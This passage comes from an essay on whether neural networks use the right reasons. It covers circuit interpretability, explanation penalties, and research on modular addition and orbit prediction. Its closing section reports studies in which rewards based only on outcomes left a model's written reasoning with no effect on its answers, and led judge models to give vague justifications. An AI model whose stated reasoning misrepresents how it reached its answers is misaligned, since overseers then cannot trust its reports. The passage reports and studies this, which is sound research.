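It is also unclear how far this result counts against the optimists. Cao and Yamins's claim that hard tasks have few solutions applies to networks of a given size, and networks with different contexts differ in design. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT are a more direct challenge because they shared a design, most of their starting weights and their training data. Neither case bears on the theorems about competent agents, because those theorems require success at many different goals and each of these networks had only one task.

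The orbit studies suggest that other behavioural tests can reveal problems that accuracy misses. The first network's R² above 0.9999 didn't show how badly it would predict forces, but watching it learn a new task did, without anyone looking inside. However, a tester has to choose which world model to test for before running the probe, and a low score doesn't show which strategy the network uses instead. Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's mechanics. Someone who suspected that the network relied on ellipses could run the probe again with labels that depended on an orbit's shape.

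### Is fitting an ellipse a wrong reason?

Ross and colleagues' definition requires a model's rules to generalize well and to fit what experts know. Kepler's ellipses easily meet the second condition, since astronomers have accepted them for centuries.

Whether they generalize depends on the orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated the paths with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. For a single planet and its sun, Newton's law gives exactly the same positions. Even testing a network on every possible orbit of this kind could not show whether it uses forces or ellipses.

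Fitting ellipses and applying Newton's law of gravity give different predictions when a third body's gravity is significant, as when Neptune pulled Uranus off its predicted path. Someone who could only fit ellipses could not have worked out where Neptune was.

Still, an ellipse is a much better reason than the grey square in the digit classifier. The square's shade matched the digit only because the researchers arranged it that way, while orbits are elliptical because of gravity. If a reason were wrong whenever a more fundamental one existed, Newton's law would be wrong too, since Einstein's theory explains Mercury's orbit better.

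Several writers therefore treat understanding as a matter of degree. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes Kepler's laws as a real advance in understanding and Newton's as a deeper one. It takes understanding something to mean having a compact model that leaves little in the data surprising. Kepler could use his laws to work out a planet's later positions from a few observations, and Newton's laws explained Kepler's.

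Freeborn makes a similar comparison with two small networks trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. The first fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. Freeborn built the assumption of an elliptical orbit into the second, so that network didn't discover the ellipse. Its estimate of how far the orbit departs from a circle was 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn credits the first network with a minimal understanding of the orbit and the second with a greater one.

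Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, and that a scientific model should also capture the mechanism that produces the data. They suspect that only such a model would work in situations very unlike its training data. This is reasonable, but they present it as speculation, and they never tested their networks with a second planet.

For certification, the intended use matters more than how fundamental the strategy is. A network that fits ellipses is acceptable for predicting where the planets of a simple solar system will be next year, but not for planning a spacecraft's route past Jupiter, because Jupiter's gravity will pull the spacecraft off its ellipse.

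### The same picture from different parts

The two skull networks make a cleaner comparison than the orbit networks, because their outputs are effectively identical for every possible input. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that visitors had bred into a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same arrangement of layers and units, starting from random weights, to draw the skull. A difference in size or design therefore can't explain why the two work so differently.

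They describe the trained network's internal organization as *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because it generates the two sides of the skull separately, although one set of instructions could have produced both. It is entangled because a change meant for one feature also alters others that should be independent of it.

One objection is that the trained network may have a tidy set of features that the researchers missed, because the features are spread across many units and visible only in certain combinations of them. Kumar and colleagues looked at such combinations and altered many weights at once, in random directions. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still broke up. They found the same contrast with two other pictures.

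Kumar and colleagues argue that how a network draws a skull matters as soon as someone wants a different skull, because a network that handles each side separately has to learn every change twice. This answers a reliabilist who would object that the network's strategy doesn't matter if the skull looks right.

Language models show signs of similar fractures. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. A single procedure for adding should have given the same total for both. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the fractures could remain, since the network trained to produce the skull is fractured even though its image has no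 visible errors.

Comparing the two skull networks doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such differences, because the networks came from two different search methods, not two runs of the same one. The bred network also needed only 24 distinct internal patterns to draw the picture, while the trained one used many more. This fits the optimists' explanation that networks of this size had more capacity than the task required. To challenge the optimists directly, researchers would need to find equally large differences between networks with barely enough capacity for their task.

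## Does looking inside a model give a unique answer?

Looking inside a small network can show how it reaches its answers when its behaviour does not. This distinguished the two skull networks, and it would show whether the two-cue model copies x1 or takes the roundabout route.

Large language models have billions of connections, so a complete record of what happens inside one would be too long to serve as an explanation. Researchers look for a shorter description that leaves out most of the network but still accounts for the model's behaviour. But several short descriptions may fit the same record, in which case underdetermination recurs.

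### Circuits and interventions

Researchers usually summarise what they find inside a model as a *circuit*, a small part of the network that they think is responsible for a particular behaviour. A transformer is made of *attention heads*, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. A circuit consists of some of these components and the connections between them.

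Researchers test whether a component matters by *intervening* on it, which means changing its value and watching the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Suppose a model reads the words A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and correctly predicts D. The researchers also run the model on a copy of the text in which random words replace the second A B C, which removes the basis for predicting D. Then they repeat the first run with one component's value copied from the second. If the model stops predicting D, the prediction depended on the original value. They can also copy a value from the first run into the second. If the model then predicts D, that value was enough to restore the answer.

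### Adding numbers on a clock face

Researchers have studied *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face, more closely than almost any other task. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can learn two different ways of doing this.

Both methods first place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network represents each number by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. These are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6.

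The *Clock* method adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is one full turn and another 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it uses the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The result, (0.5, 0.87), is the position of 2. This method requires the network to multiply values from one number by values from the other, which attention heads can do.

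The *Pizza* method averages the coordinates instead. The point halfway between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which is inside the circle in the direction of 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, is in the direction of 1. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 are on the line that runs from 7 through the centre to 1. Every answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. To treat the two ends of a line alike, it needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute without multiplying the inputs.

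The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on a clock with 59 numbers. One network had ordinary attention, while the other's attention was fixed so that both numbers always had equal weight. Several measurements suggested that the first used the Clock method and the second used the Pizza method:

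- Averaging treats both numbers alike, so a small change to either one's coordinates should affect the output in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.
- The midpoint is further from the centre when the two numbers are close together, so a Pizza network should give the correct answer a higher score for such pairs. The researchers measured this on a scale from 0, where the score depends entirely on the distance between the numbers, to 1, where distance makes no difference. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.
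- The researchers found that the networks used several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. When they left the Pizza network with only one circle, a formula based on the Pizza method accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with 75% for a Clock formula. The network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely on pairs that were certain distances apart. With three circles its accuracy was 91%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

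The second measurement is behavioural evidence, because the scores a network gives to possible answers are part of its output. It can be made without looking inside the network, but not from the final answers alone.

### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of the same method. They compare what the networks do to the *Chinese Remainder Theorem*, a way to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

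The networks do something similar but less exact. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle. A wrong answer may score well on one circle, but each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, so only the right answer scores well on all of them. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. They also proved that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the number of positions on the clock, and networks trained on clocks of many sizes followed this rule.

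They compare the Clock and Pizza methods to two programs that run the same search but store their lists differently. On this view, the networks do differ, as Zhong and colleagues said, but in how they carry out a shared plan.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the networks differ even in this way. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed a flat disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They found the same similarity between the two designs in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

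Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show that the two networks differ in some way, but the dispute is about whether they use different methods. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found that one design, which receives the two numbers' coordinates side by side instead of added together, forms a different shape. Its neurons trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The team still counts this as the same kind of representation, because the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

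### Which level matters?

Two networks can therefore share a strategy at one level of description and differ at another. All these networks compute the same function, and if McCracken and colleagues are right, they also share a plan. They may or may not combine the two numbers in the same way, and their connections differ. So we can't say whether a network adds "for the right reasons" until we specify which level matters.

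The choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a network has learned to add or has memorized a table of sums needs only the general plan. An engineer who wants to predict its mistakes needs to know whether it averages coordinates, because a network that does may have trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite. Similarly, ellipses were a good enough reason for some uses of the orbit networks but not for others.

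In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to look for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. A neuron firing can be a single step in one explanation and need an explanation of its own in another. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

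In practice, each level has its own problems. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They searched once among whole attention heads and blocks of neurons (at most 1,188 per model) and once among individual neurons (at least 229,000 per model). For each example, they picked the 10% of parts that seemed to matter most. A task's circuit consisted of the parts picked in at least half of its examples.

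Circuits made of large components were consistent, in that 89% of the parts picked for an example belonged to the task's circuit in the median case. But they weren't specific to their tasks, because switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, because switching off a task's own circuit did far more damage than switching off another's. But only 4% of the neurons picked for an example belonged to the task's circuit. A tester could therefore find parts that a model reuses throughout a task, or parts that matter mainly for that task, but had trouble finding parts that met both conditions.

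### Counting the explanations of a small network

Naming a level doesn't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation meets the agreed standards. They used networks small enough that they could list and test the possible explanations.

Their first example was a network that computed XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ, using two layers of three neurons. They wanted to know which simpler logical steps the network used. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could check separately for (1,0) and (0,1).

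The researchers first tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

A hypothetical neuron shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose its value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count every value above 0.3 as "yes", and AND if we count only values above 0.7. Its values fit both interpretations, and whether the rest of the circuit makes sense depends on how we interpret the other neurons.

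Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for each in the network. They accepted a match only if changing an intermediate step in the procedure always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both procedures passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the team started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with procedures. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, but not to one. The reduction fits the view that hard and varied tasks leave fewer possible explanations.

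The 45,500 explanations of the XOR network all describe the same computation. Méloux and colleagues knew the value of every neuron for every input, and the explanations disagree only about how to simplify that record. With full access we therefore know which calculation takes place, which we can't know from behaviour alone, but several simpler accounts of that calculation may fit equally well.

### Different circuits, same mechanism?

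The problem also occurs in larger networks. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. They searched for circuits that could complete these sentences with every other connection set to zero, and penalized each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones.

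Two of the circuits Chen and colleagues found were 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 connections, out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other. The team then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. Without the penalty, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the circuits researchers find are real causes of the behaviour, but none of them is *the* mechanism.

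However, counting shared connections makes the circuits look more different than they are. The 11 connections that all 20 circuits shared were more than 90% accurate by themselves, and three of those 11 were 87% accurate. When the researchers banned those three connections, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It did find good circuits without them when the researchers treated sentences with different name orders as separate tasks.

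Bayat Makou and colleagues found a clearer case of different circuits with the same mechanism. They asked whether models copy rare words differently from common ones, using a task in which the model sees A B C D, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words differed, which many researchers would have interpreted as evidence of two mechanisms.

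The team then took connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band and added them to a set common to all the circuits. These connections improved accuracy on other words by 81–97% as much as on words from their own band, whereas specialized connections should mainly have helped with their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between rare and common words also showed that the models used those values interchangeably.

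So measures of similarity can disagree. The circuits differed in their connections, but not noticeably in what they did or how they represented words. Much of the difference came from the search method, which found different circuits even when the researchers repeated it with new words of the same frequency. When several connections can do the same job, a method that deletes as many as possible has to keep one, and small accidents determine which one it keeps.

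To check whether these tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy a word from the text after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. The tests correctly detected two mechanisms in these models. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or specialization within a single component.

The team also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

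### Two ways to switch off a neuron

Even the results of an intervention depend on how researchers carry it out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers asked a language model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was Scar. When they removed 18 neurons, the model answered Simba, but removing 18 random neurons didn't change its answer. Yavuz asked how many such neurons are necessary and whether others could have the same effect.

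Yavuz first gave a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and chose 12 neurons that seemed important. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero made almost no difference. The chosen neurons also had similar effects on new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that they help the model recall capitals.

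Yavuz then gave each neuron the value it had on a different question, instead of setting it to zero. This had almost no effect. The neurons' values were nearly the same for every question, so they couldn't have been carrying much information about any particular city. The model needed a steady signal from them, and setting them to zero removed it, but that doesn't show that these neurons do the calculation.

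For a second experiment, Yavuz wrote questions that take two steps to answer, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from a run in which the model had answered only the first step. Three models from different companies then preferred the first-step answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Changing random neurons never had this effect.

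Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons chosen for each question. Often a few neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This happened mostly when the model had only a slight preference for the correct answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern after seeing some of the data. The models were small, and the results apply only to those neurons. Still, they show that a successful intervention may have used just one of several groups of neurons that would have worked.

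### Do we need a single explanation?

One response is to set stricter standards so that fewer explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's internal states and justify any omissions. Yavuz recommends checking any important group of neurons by swapping in values from other inputs, as well as comparing it with random neurons. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the connections that a circuit actually includes, and repeating the search to see which ones recur.

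Researchers could also use explanatory virtues to choose among the explanations that pass, most obviously by preferring the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

Another response is to use several independent methods and trust what they agree on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose judging claims about mechanisms on five dimensions instead of one. But the methods often disagree. Li and Subramani compared circuits found for the same task using two standard ways of estimating which components matter. On average, the two circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped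 more, at 56%. Agreement between two such methods would be good evidence for a circuit, but a tester can't count on getting it.

Pragmatists see no need for a single explanation, as long as the ones we have let us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

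The difficulty is deciding what an explanation has to predict. "These neurons recall the capital" correctly predicts what happens when someone sets Yavuz's 12 neurons to zero, and it gives some control over the model's answer. It wrongly predicts what happens when someone replaces the neurons' values with those from another question. Requiring an explanation to predict both results is a stricter test. A pragmatist who accepts an explanation that predicts only one of them may end up with a false belief about what the neurons do.

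### Questions that inspection can settle

The explanations of the XOR network differ on which logical steps it uses, but what happens when someone sets a particular neuron to 0.7 is a fact about the network, and any explanation that contradicts it is false. A tester can therefore get a definite answer to a narrow question like this without first choosing a complete explanation.

Users often need to know only whether a model uses a particular piece of information. Someone who has forbidden a model to use a patient's race, for example, doesn't need to know every step of the calculation. If engineers can find where the model represents race, and changing that value alone changes the answer, then the model is using race. Any acceptable account of the model would have to include this fact, at whatever level it described the rest.

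Behaviour is still part of the test because, as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers learn what an internal part does by watching how it affects the output. Researchers can also look for the mistakes that a particular method would make, as Zhong and colleagues did with numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

Showing that a model *doesn't* use something is harder. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate for it. Chen and colleagues removed each of the three most important connections for the Mary and John sentences from the full GPT-2 model on its own, and the model's accuracy stayed above 99%. When they removed any two together, accuracy fell to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections only one by one would have concluded that none of them mattered.

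## Does penalizing wrong reasons remove them?

Anyone who trains a model to avoid a cue still has to show that the model no longer uses it. A penalty on wrong reasons can fail in three ways. The explanation that researchers score may miss the model's use of the cue, the model may rely on a wrong reason that nobody listed, or accuracy may improve because of something unrelated to the explanations.

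### A cue with no slope

Suppose a misleading cue, d, such as a mark on an X-ray, is always either 0 (absent) or 1 (present) in the data. A model adds 3d² − 2d³ to its score for a disease. The slope of this curve, 6d(1 − d), is the rate at which the score changes with d.

| d | Amount added to the score | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (in the data) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
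| 1 (in the data) | 1 | 0 |

The slope is zero at both values of d that occur in the data, so a gradient penalty on d is zero for every training example, whatever its weight. Yet the mark raises the score by 1. If the score is the log-odds of disease, this can raise a patient's predicted probability of disease from 50% to 73%. If the mark added 5 instead, the same patient's probability would rise to 99.3%, and the penalty would still be zero.

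In 2017 Ross and colleagues wrote that input gradients are "necessarily faithful to the model". This is true in a narrow sense, because a gradient correctly describes how the output responds to tiny changes around one example. But a mark on an X-ray is either present or absent, and a hospital wants to know what difference the whole mark makes. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, where a model is confident. In this example, however, the slope for d is zero even for patients on the boundary.

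The curve is invented, but real networks have flat stretches too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested Inception, an image classifier, by raising the brightness of 30 photographs from zero to normal. For most of them, the network's score for its top answer had levelled off by the time brightness reached a fifth of normal. The gradient at normal brightness therefore revealed little about what had produced the score. The 2017 penalty avoids some of this problem by using log probabilities summed over the classes, which keep changing after the top probability has levelled off. It can't help if the score itself is flat.

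*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires an explanation to give a feature some credit if two inputs differ only in that feature and the model gives them different predictions. Gradients fail this requirement. Averaging the slope along a path between the two inputs is one way to meet it. For the mark, the average slope from 0 to 1 is 1, its full effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists flat stretches as a weakness of every method that uses the slope at a single point, and warns that the result of averaging depends on the starting point and path.

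### Penalizing a region instead of a point

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proposed training a model to keep its answer when irrelevant features change. They argued that penalties on local explanations work only if engineers also smooth the model heavily, which makes it less accurate.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) still penalizes the gradient, but uses its largest value anywhere in a region around each training example, varying only the marked features. In the X-ray example, a region that extends 0.1 from each value of d includes a slope of 0.54, so the penalty is no longer zero.

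Finding the largest gradient exactly is impractical for most networks, so the team estimated it by random sampling or directed search, or calculated an upper limit on it. An upper limit is the most useful for certification. For example, if the slope is never above 0.01 between d = 0 and d = 1, adding the mark can't change the score by more than 0.01.

On the digits with grey squares, an ordinary network got 22% of pictures right in the group it handled worst. The 2017 penalty raised this to 85%, and the version with an upper limit raised it to 95%. So the original penalty removed much of the problem, but not all.

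In the team's skin lesion experiments, the 2017 penalty made the network insensitive to the relevant parts of the pictures as well as the irrelevant parts. Its average accuracy across groups fell from 82% to 73%, although accuracy on the worst group rose from 52% to 63%. The sampling version did better on both, with 87% on average and 78% on the worst group. Small gradients on the irrelevant parts are therefore weak evidence by themselves, because a network that has learned very little can have them too.

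### Reasons that nobody listed

A better measure doesn't help with reasons that nobody has marked as wrong. In the pneumonia case, even with a perfect penalty on asthma, a network could still have relied on chronic lung disease or chest pain.

Suppose one proper cue and three misleading ones all match the correct answer in every training example. Penalizing one misleading cue rules out strategies that depend on it, but a network can still score perfectly by using either of the other two. If training favours simple rules, the network will probably switch to the simplest remaining cue, which may also be misleading.

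For example, when Ross and colleagues penalized a network for relying on the corners of small colour images, it switched to the top row. They counted this as a success because they had decided that the top row was an acceptable reason. If the top row had been another accident of the data, the same switch would have replaced one wrong reason with another. The penalty therefore does not solve Stanford's problem of rivals that nobody has thought of.

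An expert can partly avoid this limit by marking where the right evidence is and penalizing the model for using anything else. A doctor who outlines the lungs on an X-ray excludes every cue outside them, including cues nobody has thought of. But the outline doesn't exclude misleading cues inside the lungs. For example, if one hospital's scanner makes the whole image slightly brighter, the lungs will be brighter too.

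### Random annotations that worked just as well

Even when accuracy improves, the annotations may not be the cause. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about pictures, but such models often guess from the question alone. If the answer to most training questions about shirt colour is "white", a model can do well by answering "white" without using the picture.

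The team used a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test, so this habit fails. An ordinary model scored 40.1% on the test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train a model to depend more on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant, and both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. HINT penalizes a model when its gradients rank the parts of a picture differently than people do. SCR penalizes a model when a correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant part than to an important one.

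Shrestha and colleagues then trained the same models with useless annotations. In one version, they reversed the importance scores, so that the parts people had considered least relevant counted most. In others, they chose the scores at random, either once or in every round of training.

| Annotations | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1% | 49.1% |
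| Random, changed every round | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The small differences between the versions were not statistically significant. A model trained with human annotations and one trained with useless annotations were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions.

The researchers suspected that both methods worked by making the models forget the common answers. Accuracy on the training questions had fallen from 84% to between 70% and 76%. On a dataset whose common answers stay the same, the methods lowered accuracy from 64% to between 59% and 61%. To test this, they dropped the annotations and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to only 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

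The human annotations slightly improved the models' reasons, as measured by gradients. With these annotations, the part of the picture with the largest gradient was among the three most relevant parts for 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Both figures were low but higher than with the useless annotations, and the improvement contributed almost nothing to accuracy.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that such experiments understate the value of good annotations. In one dataset, the usual way of matching annotations to objects marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were. Some test questions were also about things missing from the image description given to the model. These problems may explain why human annotations did no better than random ones, but not why random ones helped.

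Shrestha and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every explanation penalty. In Ross and colleagues' experiment on the small colour images, penalizing everything except the corners greatly reduced the number of examples the network needed, while penalizing the corners increased it. If the penalty had merely limited how closely the network fit its training data, the choice of pixels should have mattered much less.

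### Better explanations without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, studied whether explanations and accuracy improve together. They first made pictures containing one or two crosses and a box whose position indicated the correct answer in training but the wrong answer in the test. An ordinary network learned to use the box's position and got a test AUC of 0. Training with penalties on the wrong region improved both predictions and explanations.

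They then used real chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one medical centre, and in testing, 90% came from another, so recognizing the centre was a misleading shortcut. In the other task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

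The researchers measured how much each network's most important pixels overlapped with the region marked as relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested the 2017 penalty and a similar one called GradMask, which uses the difference between the two classes' scores. A third method, ActDiff, trains the network to have similar internal values whether or not the pixels outside the marked region are shuffled. The fourth and simplest method trains the network on the shuffled pictures alone.

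| Training | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled pictures | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

For pneumonia, GradMask produced the best explanations, but its predictions were no better than chance. ActDiff made the best predictions, but its explanations were slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For enlarged hearts, training on shuffled pictures gave the best predictions but did not improve the explanations.

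Viviano and colleagues suggest that the networks may have used misleading cues inside the marked region. A network can also learn a pattern inside the region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. The researchers used fairly small datasets and made the training and test data very different, so their results don't rule out a closer relationship in other settings.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons? Evaluating Plausibility and Behavioral Change in Explanation-Guided Learning*, found a similar gap in a more controlled experiment. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a misleading cue: a coloured square in a corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, but only at chance level in the test pictures.

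Some networks were penalized when their explanations gave weight to anything outside the garment. Others had no penalty but trained on extra pictures with the background removed. The penalty increased the share of importance that explanations placed inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The extra pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. They helped most against squares and backgrounds, and less against the tint, which was still on the garment.

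Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can become less informative once people optimize for it. They accept that penalizing explanations may still work if the penalty is based on well-understood causes. But in their experiments, changing the evidence in a network's training pictures was a better way to change what the network used than scoring its explanations.

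### Training a model's stated reasoning

Language models raise the same problem, because their written reasoning can improve without having more influence on their answers.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that closely parallels the one with random annotations. The researchers trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included the steps that a standard search algorithm had taken to solve the maze. The researchers then swapped these steps between mazes, so that each maze came with unrelated steps. Models trained on the swapped steps did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The correct steps had improved performance over training on solutions alone, but apparently not because of the information they contained about each maze.

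*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that language models also improved when they trained on reasoning that always led to a wrong answer. One explanation it offers is that this reasoning often still contained valid steps. That can't explain the maze result, since all the swapped steps were about a different maze.

Still, rewarding only answers can make reasoning worse. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained language models to choose chess moves and to write their reasoning in a fixed format, including an estimated chance of winning after each candidate move. A chess program could then check the estimates. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B:

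| Training | Best move chosen | Average error in chance of winning | Chosen move had the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Examples, then rewards for answers | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Examples, then rewards for answers and reasoning | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |

Rewarding the reasoning made it much more accurate without lowering the quality of the moves. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for models that judge other models' responses. When trained only to give the right verdict, these models increasingly justified their verdicts with vague claims, and rewarding good justifications reduced this.

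These checks show that a model's stated reasons are true or agree with its answer, but the answer might have been fixed before the model wrote them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested this by cutting the reasoning short at many points and measuring how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer is just as likely with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning made no difference.

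A small model was trained on 40 tasks and rewarded only for correct answers. Its reasoning became less important on 19 of them, and by the end it had almost no effect on 18. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect and was also too vague for another model to follow, a model trained to answer immediately did as well or slightly better.

Yu and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that affected the answer. The measured importance of the reasoning rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. The reasoning also became easier for another model to follow, although this reward didn't score that. A separate reward for easy-to-follow reasoning also worked, and the improvement remained under a stricter measure not used in training. Testing on measures that weren't rewarded is a better check than repeating the rewarded measure.

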